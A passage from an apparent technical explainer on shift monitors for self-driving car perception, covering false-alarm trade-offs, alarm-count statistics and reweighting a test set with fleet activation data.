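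Regulators investigate needless braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended its evaluation in July, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. No shift monitor is known to have been involved, but the case suggests that unwanted slowdowns can occupy a manufacturer and a regulator for four years even when the regulator finds little danger.

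A monitor that only chooses which clips to upload can raise far more false alarms than would be tolerable in one that triggers braking. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive an hour a day, and a condition that the developers want to see occurs once in 50 hours of driving and lasts five minutes. A monitor that catches 80% of these cases and raises one false alarm per hour of driving sends 160 useful clips and 10,000 useless ones a day. About 1.6% of its clips are useful, compared with about 0.17% of randomly chosen clips, so it makes the search roughly nine times as efficient.

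If the developers can label only 1,000 clips a day, they can choose those with the highest scores. The order of the scores then matters more than the exact threshold. The same score can also serve several purposes, with a low threshold for uploading clips and a much higher one for slowing the car.

Developers can learn from the number of alarms without watching any clips. If a region normally produces 1,000 alarm events a day and they are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 32, so a rise to 1,200 is far too large to be chance. In practice, one odd roadside advertisement can set off hundreds of alarms on the same day, so developers should compare the rise with the variation on past days rather than with 32.

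#### Reweighting a test set

Developers can also use activations from the fleet to update their accuracy estimates. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou propose reweighting an existing test set according to the activations recorded in operation. The test images already have labels, so developers don't need to label the fleet's images for this.

Suppose a test set contains 900 frames with a low value in a channel that responds to darkness and 100 with a high value. The detector misses an object in 2% of the first group and 12% of the second, so its overall failure rate is 3%. The fleet's recordings then show that 40% of frames in operation have a high value. Each dark test frame gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each bright one a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The estimated failure rate rises to

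$$0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 12\% = 6\%$$

The cars need to send only the number of values that fall in each range, which takes far less data than video. The new estimate is less precise, however, because it depends heavily on 100 dark frames. With these weights, the 1,000 test frames give an estimate about as precise as 500 equally weighted frames would.

The estimate also assumes that frames with similar activations have similar failure rates in the test set and on the road. This could be wrong if the dark test frames show lit city streets and the fleet's dark frames show country lanes. Using more channels would separate the two, but each group would then contain fewer test frames. As with calibration scores, reweighting can't make up for conditions that are missing from the test set, but a shift monitor can help developers find frames from those conditions to label.
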